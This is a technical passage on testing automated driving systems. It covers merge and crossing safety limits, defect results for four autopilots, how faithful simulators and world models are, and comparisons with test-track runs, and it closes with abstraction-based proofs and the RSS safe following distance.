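Together these reduce driving to three situations. On an open road, the ego vehicle has to deal only with the nearest obstacle ahead, since it would reach that one first. When merging, it also has to deal with a vehicle arriving on the road or lane it is joining. When crossing a junction, it has to clear the path of an arriving vehicle or obey a traffic light. A lane change counts as a merge, and overtaking counts as two merges. No situation needs more than one front vehicle and one arriving vehicle from each direction, and the tests use at most one of each.

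### When it is safe to merge

Suppose the ego vehicle is on a slip road, xe metres before the point where it joins a main road, and is travelling at speed ve. Another vehicle is arriving on the main road at the speed limit vl, with xa metres to go to the same point. A third vehicle is standing still on the main road, xf metres beyond it. Three functions describe what a vehicle can do:

- B(v) is the distance it needs to brake from speed v to a standstill.
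- AT(v, x) is the time it takes to cover x metres while accelerating from speed v.
- AV(v, x) is the speed it has reached at the end of those x metres.

The ego vehicle can wait safely as long as it can stop before the merging point, so B(ve) ≤ xe. If it goes instead, it gets there after AT(ve, xe) seconds. By then the arriving vehicle has covered vl·AT(ve, xe) metres, and the distance it has left must be enough for it to stop. This gives

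B(vl) + vl·AT(ve, xe) ≤ xa.

The ego vehicle reaches the merging point at speed AV(ve, xe) and must then be able to stop behind the stationary vehicle, so

B(AV(ve, xe)) ≤ xf.

If braking b and acceleration a are constant, the functions are B(v) = v²/2b, AV(v, x) = √(v² + 2ax) and AT(v, x) = (AV(v, x) − v)/a. With b = 5 m/s², a = 2 m/s², vl = 15 m/s, ve = 5 m/s and xe = 10 m, the ego vehicle reaches the merging point at √65 ≈ 8.06 m/s after 1.53 seconds. In that time the arriving vehicle covers 23.0 metres, and it needs another 22.5 metres to stop, so xa must be at least about 45.5 metres. The ego vehicle needs 65 ÷ 10 = 6.5 metres to stop, so xf must be at least 6.5 metres. If the arriving vehicle starts only 40 metres away, the ego vehicle should wait. It can do so because it needs 2.5 metres to stop and is 10 metres from the merging point.

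These limits are mostly pessimistic, because a real arriving vehicle may slow down early and the vehicle in front may be moving. But the formula has no separate reaction time. If the arriving vehicle takes one second to start braking, it covers another 15 metres, which raises the limit to 60.5 metres unless B already includes the delay.

For a crossing, the ego vehicle must leave the junction before the arriving vehicle reaches it. With the same numbers and a junction 24 metres across, the ego vehicle needs 3.84 seconds, so the arriving vehicle must be at least 58 metres away. At traffic lights, the ego vehicle must enter before yellow ends and leave before the cross street turns green. In the tests by Li and colleagues, yellow lasts three seconds and all lights then stay red for two. The ego vehicle would enter after 1.5 seconds and leave after 3.8, so it may go.

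### Why one test could replace thousands

At xa = 45.5 and xf = 6.5, the ego vehicle has just enough room. If it can merge safely there, the physics of the model implies that it can also merge safely wherever both distances are larger, by making the same maneuver.

Li and colleagues also assume that the software has a property they call rationality, meaning that if a system merges safely at one pair of distances, it will also merge safely at every pair where both distances are at least as large. The physics guarantees only that a safe manoeuvre exists, but a rational system must also find it.

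A single test at the hardest pair of distances would cover all 86,350 pairs (275 × 314) at or above the limits in the example, counting in whole metres up to 320. Testers would still have to repeat this for other speeds and starting points, and check that the system waits when it should. But they would have a reason to expect similar results from test sets with equal coverage, which the paper requires of any test method.

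### Tests of four autopilots

Li and colleagues tested Apollo, Autoware and the autopilots built into the simulators CARLA and LGSVL. The ego vehicle had to merge, change lanes, cross a main road at a yield sign and cross at traffic lights. It started with just enough room to stop. The team varied xa and xf from 0 to 320 metres in 40-metre steps, then used finer steps wherever an autopilot switched from waiting to going. The autopilots received the other vehicles' positions and speeds directly, so the tests did not involve perception.

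In 14,506 tests, the team found 3,962 defects. The table adds up their results for each autopilot.

| Autopilot | Tests | Collisions | Software failures | Blocked the arriving vehicle | Broke a junction rule | Tests with a defect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo | 4,654 | 23 | 667 | 212 | 517 | 30% |
| Autoware | 2,269 | 184 | 0 | 0 | 331 | 23% |
| CARLA | 3,294 | 395 | 0 | 0 | 348 | 23% |
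| LGSVL | 4,289 | 803 | 0 | 0 | 482 | 30% |
| All four | 14,506 | 1,405 | 667 | 212 | 1,678 | 27% |

Yield-sign crossings had the highest share of defects, at 50%, and merging the lowest, at 17%. The junction rules forbid, for example, stopping inside the junction or being there at the same time as the arriving vehicle. In about two thirds of the collisions, the arriving vehicle ran into the ego vehicle, for instance when Autoware pulled out and then stopped at the merging point.

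Most defects occurred around the switch from waiting to going. In one group of tests, Apollo was standing at the merging point with the arriving vehicle 90 metres away. The calculated limit was 59.5 metres, so Apollo could have gone at once or waited. Instead, Apollo set off just as the other vehicle reached the merging point, and hit it in the side. At traffic lights, LGSVL's autopilot set off on green, braked when the light turned yellow a moment later, and stopped in the junction. It broke a rule in all 53 of its traffic-light tests.

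The overall 27% comes from a search aimed at failures, so it is not a failure rate for traffic. It is also a poor basis for ranking the four systems. Autoware had no defects in its 381 lane-change tests because it never changed lanes, even when it had plenty of room. CARLA's autopilot had an unrealistic advantage because it could stop from 20 m/s in 26 metres, while Apollo needed 50. From 5 m/s it braked at 15.6 m/s², about as hard as the impossible braking in the earlier cut-in example. Limits calculated from such braking are too short for a real car.

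### Where more room led to a crash

Rationality did not hold in several of these tests. At 10 m/s, with the arriving vehicle 60 metres behind, Apollo changed lanes safely when the stationary vehicle in the new lane was 60, 65 or 70 metres ahead, but the arriving vehicle hit Apollo when the stationary vehicle was 75 metres or more ahead. At 5 m/s, with the arriving vehicle at least 160 metres behind, Apollo changed lanes safely when the stationary vehicle was 35 metres ahead. Its software failed at every tested distance from 40 to 160 metres, but worked again from 165 metres.

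Another case was safe but still irrational. When merging at 15 m/s, Apollo mostly went first if the arriving vehicle was 65 to 80 metres away, but waited if it was 90 to 150 metres away. This happened because a more distant vehicle had time to shift sideways within its lane and pass, while a closer one did not and stopped to let Apollo in. The anomaly came from the two vehicles reacting to each other, which the model leaves out when it treats responsibility as one-way.

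Joseph Sifakis, a co-author of the paper, draws a general conclusion from these results in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (September 2026). He argues that success in the hardest situations does not guarantee success in easier ones, even if testers only remove some vehicles or increase the distances. Engineers usually assume that it does. For example, they test a real-time computer at maximum load and infer that it will cope with less. Sifakis therefore questions whether worst-case testing has any value for AI agents.

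The 2024 tests support the claim about distances. They are weaker evidence about removing vehicles, because the team did not vary the number of vehicles. They also can't show that AI caused the irrationality. Sifakis attributes it to AI systems' lack of understanding and common sense, but these autopilots worked from exact positions and did not need a neural network to recognise anything. Li and colleagues acknowledged that such anomalies could come from neural networks or from careless design.

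### What remains for learned planners

Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) later applied the same method to learned driving in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots*. They tested InterFuser, MILE, Transfuser and LMDrive, which all drive from simulated sensor data. All four had safety problems, including collisions, traffic violations, unintended route changes and leaving the road. Their top speeds were only 4 to 6.5 m/s, which the researchers warn could hide faults that appear at higher speeds.

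The method needs B, AT and AV, but a network does not supply them, so the team measured them, for example by moving an obstacle further away until the vehicle stopped in time. MILE, whose network controls acceleration and braking directly, needed 2.4 metres to stop from both 4 m/s and 5 m/s, which no constant deceleration can produce. A network may also brake differently for a white van than for a dark car, and a braking distance that depends only on speed cannot express this.

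Even so, the calculated positions led to a clear fault. InterFuser approached a merge at 4 m/s, and the calculated limit for the arriving vehicle was 4.2 metres. When that vehicle was 7.5 metres away and the stationary vehicle was at least 40 metres ahead, InterFuser pulled out and the arriving vehicle hit it in 64 of 65 runs. At 10 metres it merged safely in all 65 runs, and at 5 metres it waited in all but three, so a test set with steps of 5 metres would have missed most of the problem.

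The team ran every test five times because CARLA can produce different sensor data for the same situation. In one test of merging from a standstill, InterFuser merged safely twice, waited safely once, hit the arriving vehicle once and was hit by it once. A single pass in such a test is therefore weak evidence that the system would pass again, even from the same starting positions.

This randomness also makes rationality harder to test. When InterFuser merged at 4 m/s with the arriving vehicle 25 metres away, one of five runs ended in a collision when the stationary vehicle was 280 metres ahead, and none did when it was closer. Li and colleagues count this as an anomaly, but it may be chance, since five runs without a collision are compatible with a crash probability as high as 45%. To compare an easy case with a hard one, testers would need enough runs of each to estimate its crash probability.

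One of the lane-change results is much less likely to be due to chance. The arriving vehicle started level with the point where InterFuser would enter that vehicle's lane, so InterFuser should have waited. It waited in all five runs with the stationary vehicle 320 metres ahead and in all five at 400 metres, but at 360 metres it drove into the arriving vehicle in all five. An obstacle that far away should make no difference to a vehicle that never exceeds 5 m/s.

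For learned planners, then, the reduction still helps engineers find faults and decide who caused a crash. The CARLA Leaderboard, a public benchmark that all four systems had used, does not help with deciding who caused a crash. It multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty for each incident, such as 0.60 for hitting a vehicle. A system that finishes its route with one such collision scores 60, whether or not it could have avoided the collision. The team's results differed greatly from the Leaderboard's.

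The reduction is much less useful for deciding what to leave out. Under the traffic rules, a parked lorry or a third car may be irrelevant to a merge, but an end-to-end network receives the whole image and may react to either. A test with three vehicles on an otherwise empty road can't rule out such reactions.

### From safe situations to a safe route

Testing situations separately is enough only if safety in each one makes the whole journey safe. For this, Li and colleagues rely on a 2024 proof by Marius Bozga and Joseph Sifakis. They cite it as showing that, under certain assumptions about the autopilot, a vehicle that drives safely and legally in each successive situation does so over the whole route.

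A vehicle stays safe along its whole route if it enters the first situation in a state from which it can stay safe, stays safe in each situation, and leaves each one in a state from which it can handle the next. In the merging example, the constraint B(AV(ve, xe)) ≤ xf meets this last condition by ensuring that the ego vehicle joins the main road slowly enough to stop behind the vehicle ahead, as the open-road situation then requires.

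This works on a real road only if other road users obey the rules, so the argument excludes drivers who run red lights. The tested situations must also cover every road pattern on the route. The 2024 paper leaves four-way intersections and roundabouts for later work, and its tests involve no pedestrians or cyclists.

Each test starts in the middle of a drive, so position and speed must also fully describe the vehicle's state. They do not for three of the four autopilots in the 2024 study. Apollo needs 50 metres to stop from 20 m/s, and it covers the last 20.4 of them after slowing to 15 m/s. If it starts braking at 15 m/s, it needs 31.7 metres because its braking force builds up gradually. A test that starts at 15 m/s therefore differs from a drive that passes through 15 m/s with the brakes already on.

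Finally, the system must be safe in every configuration of each situation, but testers can try only some of them. They can infer the rest from the hardest cases only if rationality holds and the system responds the same way each time. In the 2024 study, the team had to hold random settings constant and change how Autoware schedules its modules to get repeatable results. All four autopilots failed in at least two of the four situations, so the proof could not establish that any of them was safe on a route.

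If the evidence for each situation is only statistical, the risks add up. On a route with 100 situations, each with a crash probability of 1 in 100,000, the probability of a crash could be as high as 1 in 1,000. Vehicles that are individually safe can also cause problems together. Sifakis mentions a case in which automated vehicles blocked an intersection for hours, although each was following its programmed logic.

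Li and colleagues conclude that developers should use traditional design methods for decision-making and limit AI to perception. Explicit braking and acceleration rules would let engineers check some of these conditions before testing. But Apollo and Autoware have such rules and still failed, so engineers would have to design the planner to meet the conditions and show that it does.

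## What simulation represents and what it leaves out

Li and colleagues' tests of Apollo and Autoware bypassed perception, so they could not reveal a failure to detect another vehicle. Engineers who want to test for such failures must also simulate what the sensors pick up. This takes more computing, and the simulated data may not affect the software as real data would.

### The simulation loop

A closed-loop simulation repeats four steps:

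1. From the current state of the world, s, the simulator produces an observation, o = g(s). This is either a list of road users or artificial sensor data.
2. The driving system chooses an action, a = π(o), such as braking.
3. The other road users act too, b = h(s).
4. The simulator advances the world to its next state, s′ = f(s, a, b).

*Lao Siji* (2026), a paper on end-to-end driving, runs this loop ten times a second, so a ten-second scenario takes 100 cycles. Only π is the software under test; g models the sensors, h models the people on the road, and f models the vehicles' physics. An error in one cycle carries over to the next, because a car that brakes slightly too late is closer to the obstacle when the next observation arrives.

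*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl et al., 2026) distinguishes two ways in which flawed models mislead testers. If the simulated world is easier than the real one, the system passes tests it would fail on the road, which gives testers false confidence. If the simulator itself causes failures, these false alarms lead developers to spend time on faults the real car does not have.

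### A pedestrian in low sun

Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 14 m/s (about 50 km/h) when a pedestrian steps into its path 25 metres ahead and stays there. In good light, the perception system detects the pedestrian almost at once. The car starts braking half a second later, at 7 m/s². It covers 7 metres before braking and 14 metres while braking, so it stops 4 metres short of the pedestrian.

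In low sun, the perception system detects the pedestrian half a second late, so the car travels another 7 metres without slowing and hits the pedestrian at about 6.5 m/s (23 km/h). Whether a simulated test reveals this failure depends on what input the simulator gives the driving system.

| Method | What the system receives | Result in low sun |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Object-level simulation | The pedestrian's exact position, at once | Stops 4 m short |
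| Object-level simulation with perception errors | A list with errors drawn from a model | Hits the pedestrian, if the model includes such delays |
| Replay of a recorded drive | The original sensor data | Late detection, with no outcome |
| Sensor-level simulation | Artificial sensor data | Hits the pedestrian, if the artificial sun acts on perception like the real one |

**Object-level simulation** tests the planner without rendering images or running perception networks. It can reveal a planner that brakes too gently or cannot decide whether to yield, but even when it correctly passes the planner, the result gives false confidence about the car as a whole. Leaving out images and perception also makes it the method that needs the least computation, so engineers can run the large grids and long searches described earlier.

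**A perception error model** adds realistic mistakes to the exact list. Engineers run the real perception software on recordings where everyone's position is known, measure how often it misses or misplaces someone, and sample similar errors during the simulation. In *PEM*, Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023) developed a procedure for fitting such models to data and used them to compare camera, lidar and combined set-ups in simulation without modelling the sensors. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) describes the approach as a way to make simulation more faithful with little computation. The labelled recordings are the main expense.

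How a simulation models missed detections strongly affects how often it produces the half-second delay. Suppose perception misses a pedestrian in 10% of camera frames, at ten frames a second, so that five misses in a row cause the delay. If the model draws each frame independently, this happens once in 100,000 approaches. But glare lasts across frames, so one miss makes the next more likely. If low sun causes the delay in one approach in 50, the independent model understates its frequency by a factor of 2,000.

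*EMPERROR* (2024) uses a learned error model in which errors depend on the scene, such as the relative positions of objects. It then searches for plausible errors that push the planner towards a violation. The paper notes that errors are specific to a detector's architecture and weights. Engineers who retrain the detector therefore need to check the error model again. A model fitted to recordings without low sun will also not contain the delay.

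**Log replay** has the advantage of using images recorded in real sunlight. If the fleet once recorded a pedestrian in such light, engineers can feed the recording to every new release and measure when it detects the person. The only computing needed is to run the software, but a car must already have driven past that pedestrian. The recording also doesn't change when the new release brakes. The next image still comes from wherever the original car was, so the test measures the detection delay but can't show whether the car would have stopped.

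Some benchmarks fall between replay and a closed loop. According to *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), the first version of NAVSIM lets the system plan once from recorded data and then follows that plan for a few seconds in a scene that does not react. The second version adds synthetic observations that depend on what the system did in the first stage. Bench2Drive, which runs in CARLA, is fully closed-loop and has reactive traffic.

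Sensor-level simulation tests perception and planning together. *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) examined 1,200 such runs of Apollo and found 11 that ended in a collision, an unnecessary stop or the wrong destination. In one collision, Apollo never detected a deer at an intersection. Object-level simulation would have missed this failure because it would have included the deer in the list of objects it gives the planner.

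This method needs a detailed 3D world, models of each sensor and enough computing power to run the perception networks, and its results still depend on the rendering. Rendering the sun as a bright disc that leaves the pedestrian clearly visible would give false confidence, while exaggerating the glare would raise a false alarm. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) similarly argues that matching the nominal intensity of artificial rain is not enough, and that testers should check both that the rain itself is realistic and that perception responds to it as it does to real rain.

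### Generating sensor data for end-to-end systems

An end-to-end network has no point where engineers can insert an exact object list or a perception error model, so they can't use either of these methods, which need less computation. Every closed-loop test of such a network has to generate sensor data, and developers increasingly do this with neural networks instead of hand-built 3D worlds.

Neural reconstruction starts with a recorded drive. One technique, 3D Gaussian splatting, represents the street as many small coloured blobs and adjusts them until the rendered images match the recorded ones. The simulator can then show the street from wherever the system under test steers the car. *Lao Siji* uses three simulators of this type: AlpaSim, HUGSIM and Odyssey. In the example, the car could brake and receive images from its new position, with the sun as the camera recorded it.

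These images get worse if the car strays far from the recorded route. If it swerves around the pedestrian into another lane, the simulator may need to show a side of a parked van that no camera filmed. Waymo (2026) gives this as a reason for using a world model, a neural network that generates each new set of sensor data from the preceding data and the car's actions. It can therefore fill in views that nobody recorded.

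*The Waymo World Model* (February 2026) introduces a simulation model of the same name. Waymo built it by further training Genie 3, a general model that Google DeepMind had trained on a very large and varied collection of videos, to produce lidar data as well as camera images. Engineers can change the road layout, the behaviour of other road users, the weather and the time of day, and can generate situations the fleet has never encountered, such as a tornado or an elephant on the road. They can also rerun a recorded drive to see whether the car could safely have proceeded instead of yielding. The announcement gives no measurements of how closely the driving system's behaviour in generated scenes matches its behaviour in real ones.

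Other developers have concentrated on particular weaknesses of generated data:

- **Drift.** In a closed loop, the model's output becomes its next input, so small errors can build up. *HelloWorld* (2026), a model with two billion parameters, adapts to this by training on sequences it generated itself.
- **Speed and missing views.** *Xiaomi Auto World Model* (2026) combines both techniques. The reconstruction, which now takes seconds instead of hours, keeps the geometry stable, and the generative part fills in areas that the recording does not show.
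- **Several sensors.** *World Models* (2026) observes that most generative models produce only images, whereas production vehicles routinely combine camera, lidar and radar. HelloWorld generates synchronised images for seven cameras and can add lidar data.

*X-World 1.6* (2026) describes the complete loop with an end-to-end system. Each test begins with a real recording from before the event, which gives the system time to perceive and respond. The developers also use the loop for training, with rewards for safety, progress, comfort and staying in the centre of the lane. Their road testers noticed better driving, but the paper reports no measurements from the road.

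Using the same simulator for training and testing makes the test results weaker evidence. A network can learn to rely on quirks of the generated world, such as pedestrians who always appear with a sharp outline, and a test in that world would not expose the problem. Lambertenghi and colleagues advise developers to keep evaluation data separate from the data used to train the driving system and the simulator. They also warn that a simulator can match its recordings well and still be wrong once the car leaves the recorded path.

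### When a generated run counts as evidence

Generative simulators can produce a great many dangerous-looking runs, in some of which the simulator itself caused the danger. Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *WM-Cov*, propose a way to decide which runs to count. They compare the conditions the engineers requested with those that occurred, then discard runs that are implausible or repeat an earlier failure. If Ω_req is the set of requested conditions and Ω_valid the set that appears in valid runs, then

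valid coverage = |Ω_valid ∩ Ω_req| ÷ |Ω_req|.

Suppose engineers request ten combinations of lighting and pedestrian behaviour. The simulator produces eight of them but leaves out the low sun requested in the other two. In two of the eight, the pedestrian vanishes halfway across the road in every run. The simulator has realised 80% of the requested combinations, but valid coverage is 60%.

A crash counts as a valid failure if it is plausible, repeatable and relevant to the driving system, for example when another driver fails to yield. An emergency stop caused by a broken connection in the map is an artifact and doesn't count. Safe runs count towards coverage if they are plausible. A failure counts only for the planner that produced it, because a different planner would have changed what happened.

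Testing can stop when recent runs have added almost no valid coverage and revealed hardly any new types of failure, and the uncertainty interval around the failure probability is narrow. The share of artifacts must also be low, and every required condition must have valid runs. The engineers choose the thresholds. Like the discovery curve for scenario libraries, this rule measures how much more the same source could reveal. If a world model never generates glare strong enough to delay detection, the curve will flatten even though such glare was never tested.

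Cui and colleagues first applied the method to 1,219 traffic events generated by TeraSim. They classified 230 as valid failures, 299 as valid dangerous situations and 690, or 57%, as artifacts. When they selected 100 events for coverage alone, 58 were artifacts and only 17 were valid failures. Their method selected 99 valid failures and no artifacts, with almost the same coverage. The method penalises events already scored as likely artifacts, so its results depend on the quality of those scores.

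The team checked its labels on a sample of 141 events. The artifact labels agreed completely, but only 41% of all labels matched exactly, mainly because of disagreements about duplicates. The number of distinct failures is therefore much less certain than the number of artifacts.

They then tested UniAD and VAD, the two end-to-end networks from Geng and colleagues' adversarial tests, in DriveArena, which generates camera images with a world model. Of 360 requested runs, 304 produced a complete closed-loop record. The share was 97% for 5-second runs and 72% for 7.5-second runs. In one group of longer runs, UniAD never responded, so a tester who counted any run without a crash as a pass would have passed a planner that was not driving. The requests included fog, rain and construction work, but the team did not evaluate how realistic the images were. The 304 complete records are therefore evidence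 that the software chain worked, but they do little to show whether the networks perceived these conditions as they would on a real road.

### Comparing simulation with a test track

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) checked simulated results with a real car. They built a digital copy of part of a California test track from hundreds of gigabytes of lidar, camera and location data. In their scenario, a car running Apollo turns right while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates and walks on. They varied when the pedestrian started, how far the pedestrian walked before hesitating and how long the hesitation lasted.

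The car came within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian, measured between their centres, in 2% of 1,294 simulations. The team chose two of these unsafe cases, three that were only just safe and two that were clearly safe. They ran the seven cases 23 times on the track, with a dummy on a motorised platform.

| Simulated result | Unsafe on the track | Safe on the track |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unsafe | 5 | 3 |
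| Safe | 1 | 14 |

Five of the eight runs that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe on the track (62.5%), and 14 of the 15 that were safe in simulation were also safe on the track (93.3%). The samples are small. Even if the eight runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the first figure would extend from about 24% to 91%. The single run in the lower left of the table is the worrying kind of error, because the car stayed 5.85 metres from the pedestrian in simulation but came within 1.94 metres on the track.

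The one collision in the track tests happened after Apollo failed to detect the dummy for at least a second, twice the delay in the low-sun example. The team attributed one of the other five unsafe runs to a wrong prediction of the pedestrian's path and four to planning faults, where Apollo alternated between yielding and going first. Object-level simulation might have exposed the planning faults but not the missed detection, because it skips the detection step. The simulation had classed the collision case as unsafe, but the simulated car may have failed for a different reason, since the team diagnosed the causes from the track data.

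Some of the disagreement came from the track. The car's starting position varied with GPS errors, and a person triggered the dummy by hand after a countdown. In one case, the minimum distance ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres over five runs. To separate these effects, Fremont and colleagues measured what happened in four track runs and simulated each run five times with the same timings. On a measure that combines errors in position and time, the simulated and real trajectories differed by about 5 to 11 metres or seconds at the worst point, while repeated simulations differed from each other by only 1 to 4. The team concluded that the simulator was not accurate enough for guarantees from simulation to carry over to the real car.

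Setting up the track took eight people half a day, and about 25 runs took the other half. Comparisons with end-to-end systems on public roads are even harder. *DriveE2E* (2025), a benchmark built from recordings of real intersections, includes no controlled road tests because traffic never repeats and staging it would endanger others. The models would also need to be adapted to a real car's sensors and controls.

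Some developers have partly compared simulation with road tests. *Sim2Val* (2025) took events from road tests of an end-to-end system, replayed the first two seconds of each and simulated the next eight in a closed loop. Measures such as the distance to the nearest road user were highly correlated between simulation and road. High correlation does not guarantee that the simulated values are accurate, however. A simulator that always made this distance two metres too large would correlate perfectly with reality and still miss collisions.

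*Sim2Val* uses the correlation in a way that tolerates such a bias. If R is the average result on the road, S₁ the simulated average for the same events and S₂ the simulated average for a much larger set, the corrected estimate is

R − β(S₁ − S₂),

where β reflects how strongly road and simulated results vary together. A constant error of two metres appears in both S₁ and S₂ and cancels out. With a correlation of 0.9 and a very large simulated set, the variance falls to 1 − 0.9² = 19% of its original value, which is equivalent to having about five times as many road events. This works only if the extra simulated events come from the same kind of traffic as the road events.

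*VP-AutoTest* (2025) compared a platform that combines virtual and physical testing with real road tests, and reported closely matching trajectories. But similar trajectories can lead to different verdicts. In the low-sun example, the car has 4 metres to spare at 14 m/s, so a 0.3-second error in the simulated detection time is enough to turn a stop into a collision. With the pedestrian 60 metres ahead, the same error would not change the result.

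Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of differences between simulation and reality. Of these, 132 compared the two directly, but only 34 reported safety outcomes such as crashes or near misses, and only eight reported pass rates or how often a driver had to take over. Eight studies tested a complete end-to-end system. They call for sets of paired runs that include all four combinations of pass and fail, as in the table above, and for separate results on cases near the pass mark. Until such data exist for current systems, nobody can say how often a system that passes in a generated world would fail on the road.

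### When the other road users are wrong

A simulator can reproduce sunlight perfectly and still have a pedestrian who behaves unrealistically. Fremont and colleagues' comparison does not test whether the pedestrian's behavior is realistic, because the dummy followed the same kind of fixed path as the simulated pedestrian. Their agreement figures would be the same even if no real person ever hesitated the way the simulated pedestrian did.

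In the AlpaSim tests in *Lao Siji*, the other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the ego vehicle does. If the original driver slowed gently for the pedestrian but the system under test brakes hard, the car behind still follows its recording and can hit the ego vehicle. The collision is a false alarm if a real driver would have braked in time. Replay can also give false confidence. If a recorded driver made room for the original car, the simulated driver makes room for the ego vehicle too, even if the ego vehicle merges much more abruptly.

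Reactive models don't restrict other road users to fixed paths, but they require assumptions about how people respond. Engineers can write rules, fit a traffic model to measurements or train a neural network on recorded drives. A model that reproduces average speeds and gaps may still omit rare behavior, such as a person stopping in the middle of the road. People may also treat a driverless car differently from the human-driven cars in the recordings. Of the studies Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed, 50 addressed realistic traffic, but only 12 addressed realistic pedestrians and other vulnerable road users.

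World models make this kind of error harder to isolate. In a conventional simulator, engineers can replace the behaviour model h and leave the rendering g unchanged. A world model can generate a person's appearance and movement together, so when the ego vehicle brakes late, the cause may be an unrealistic image or an unrealistic step into the road. Waymo's engineers can specify what other road users do, which separates behaviour from appearance but makes the behaviour an assumption of the test.

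### Judging whether a simulator is good enough

No simulation model is valid for every purpose. Braun, Steimle and colleagues (2024), in *A Concept for Semi-Automatic Configuration of Sufficiently Valid Simulation Setups*, define a model's validity domain as the operating conditions under which it is accurate enough for its intended use. They propose attaching a contract to each model, with an assumption A about the conditions and a guarantee G about the accuracy. A model suits a test if

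A_test ⊆ A_model and G_model ⊆ G_test.

The model must work in all the test's conditions and be at least as accurate as the test requires. For example, engineers might have validated a camera model with the sun at least 15 degrees above the horizon and found its detection times accurate to 0.1 seconds. That is accurate enough for the pedestrian test, but the test puts the sun at 5 degrees, so the model does not qualify. Software can compare the contracts automatically, which is useful with thousands of tests. It can also monitor whether a run leaves the validity domain, but someone still has to establish the contracts by measurement.

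A simulation can be invalid even when each of its component models is valid, for instance if an accurate camera model and an accurate lidar model disagree about timing. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) examined five frameworks for assessing credibility and found that all were designed for single models. The frameworks also rely largely on what suppliers report about their own models and offer few ways to verify it independently. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) argues that test results have value as safety evidence only if developers validate the simulator, the scenario database, the methods for selecting scenarios and estimating their parameters, and the track equipment.

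The purpose of the assessment determines which gaps are acceptable. Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for safety, allows idealised perception in its virtual tests and combines them with physical checks. Lambertenghi and colleagues consider this suitable for a limited assessment, but note that it does not show that a car's perception is robust. A car could do well in such simulations and still detect a pedestrian late in low sun.

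The first international standard for qualifying whole simulators for automated driving, ISO/PAS 34506, appeared on 7 October 2026. According to Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published*, it provides for qualification at three levels:

- **Performance** of the simulation environment. For the low-sun test, engineers could compare detection times in simulated and real glare.
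- **Development process.** They could document how they built the glare model, which data they used and how they control changes to it.
- **Usage.** They could show that the people running the test kept within the conditions for which they had validated the simulator.

Experts from the University of Warwick and Transport Canada led work on the standard. Anctil, Khastgir and colleagues had earlier checked a qualification method against physical track tests (*Investigating approaches for qualifying virtual testing platforms for automated vehicle certification*). Manufacturers can use the standard to support the evidence on simulation that new international regulations require.

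The standard covers both open-loop and closed-loop environments but excludes the validation of individual models, such as those for sensors or vehicle dynamics (ISO, 2026). Engineers therefore have to validate the camera model separately. The standard also does not evaluate the driving system, so a system can still fail a test run in a qualified simulator. A representative of Wayve, which develops automated driving software and contributed to the standard, told Highways News that the company hoped the standard would expand to cover the latest simulation methods.

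Engineers may also need to repeat part of the validation when they change the driving system, even if the simulator stays the same. A retrained detector can respond differently to the same artificial glare, so a comparison that showed matching detection times for the old release may not hold for the new one.

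## What can be proved on an abstract model

A proof can cover every possible course of events at once, whereas a simulated run covers only one, however realistic the simulator. But a proof requires a model simple enough to reason about. To make the result useful for the real car, engineers try to build an over-approximation, a model that allows everything the real system can do and possibly more.

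### A braking car in five states

Suppose a car approaches a stationary lorry. A small diagram can describe this with five states: far from the lorry, near it and braking, near it and not braking, stopped, and crashed. Arrows show which state can follow which. One arrow leads from "far" to "near and braking", because this car always begins to brake in time, and another leads from there to "stopped". A third leads from "near and not braking" to "crashed". No arrow leads into "near and not braking", so the car never crashes.

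An engineer now simplifies the diagram by merging the two "near" states and keeping all the arrows. Every path through the old diagram still exists, so the new one is an over-approximation. But it also has a path that the car cannot take, from "far" to "near" to "crashed". A model checker would report this path as a counterexample, and the counterexample would be spurious.

To remove it, the engineer retraces the path in the detailed diagram and looks for the step where it breaks. The car that arrives near the lorry is braking, while the car that crashes is not, so the model must record whether the car is braking. Once it does, no path leads to "crashed", and the proof also holds for the real car. Programs can repeat this cycle of checking and refining automatically. In such a small example, refinement just brings back the original diagram. A larger model might also leave out the car's lane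 and the lorry's colour, and the refined version could still omit them. For some systems, though, the cycle keeps adding detail until the model is too large to check.

Tests, by contrast, can miss real faults. Suppose low sun can delay detection, which adds an arrow from "far" to "near and not braking". Ten test drives in good light all end in "stopped", but an eleventh in low sun could end in a crash, which would reveal a real fault.

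| Method | If it finds no violation | If it finds a violation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proof on an over-approximation | The real system is safe too | The violation may be spurious |
| Test of the real system | Untested cases may still fail | The failure is real |

The refined diagram does not contain the extra arrow, so it no longer allows everything the car can do. The proof is still correct about the diagram, but it does not carry over to a car in low sun. Luckcuck (2021), in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, calls this difference between design-time models and the real world the reality gap. He notes that choosing the level of abstraction takes as much care in formal verification as in testing and simulation.

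### A safe following distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a widely used set of driving rules that comes with a proof. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, developed it at Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance technology. They considered scenario tests weak evidence of safety, but they ruled out proving that a car will never be in a crash, because a car with traffic on all sides cannot avoid a neighbour that steers into it. RSS, which is based on the duty of care in tort law, instead aims for a car that never causes a crash.

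For a car following another, the rule assumes the worst behaviour that the model permits:

1. The ego vehicle, at speed v, takes ρ seconds to respond and may accelerate at a during that time. It covers vρ + ½aρ² and reaches the speed v + aρ.
2. It then brakes at a rate of at least b, which takes no more than (v + aρ)²/2b.
3. The car in front, at speed w, brakes from the start at its maximum rate B and stops after w²/2B.

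The safe gap is therefore

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/2b − w²/2B,

or zero if this is negative.

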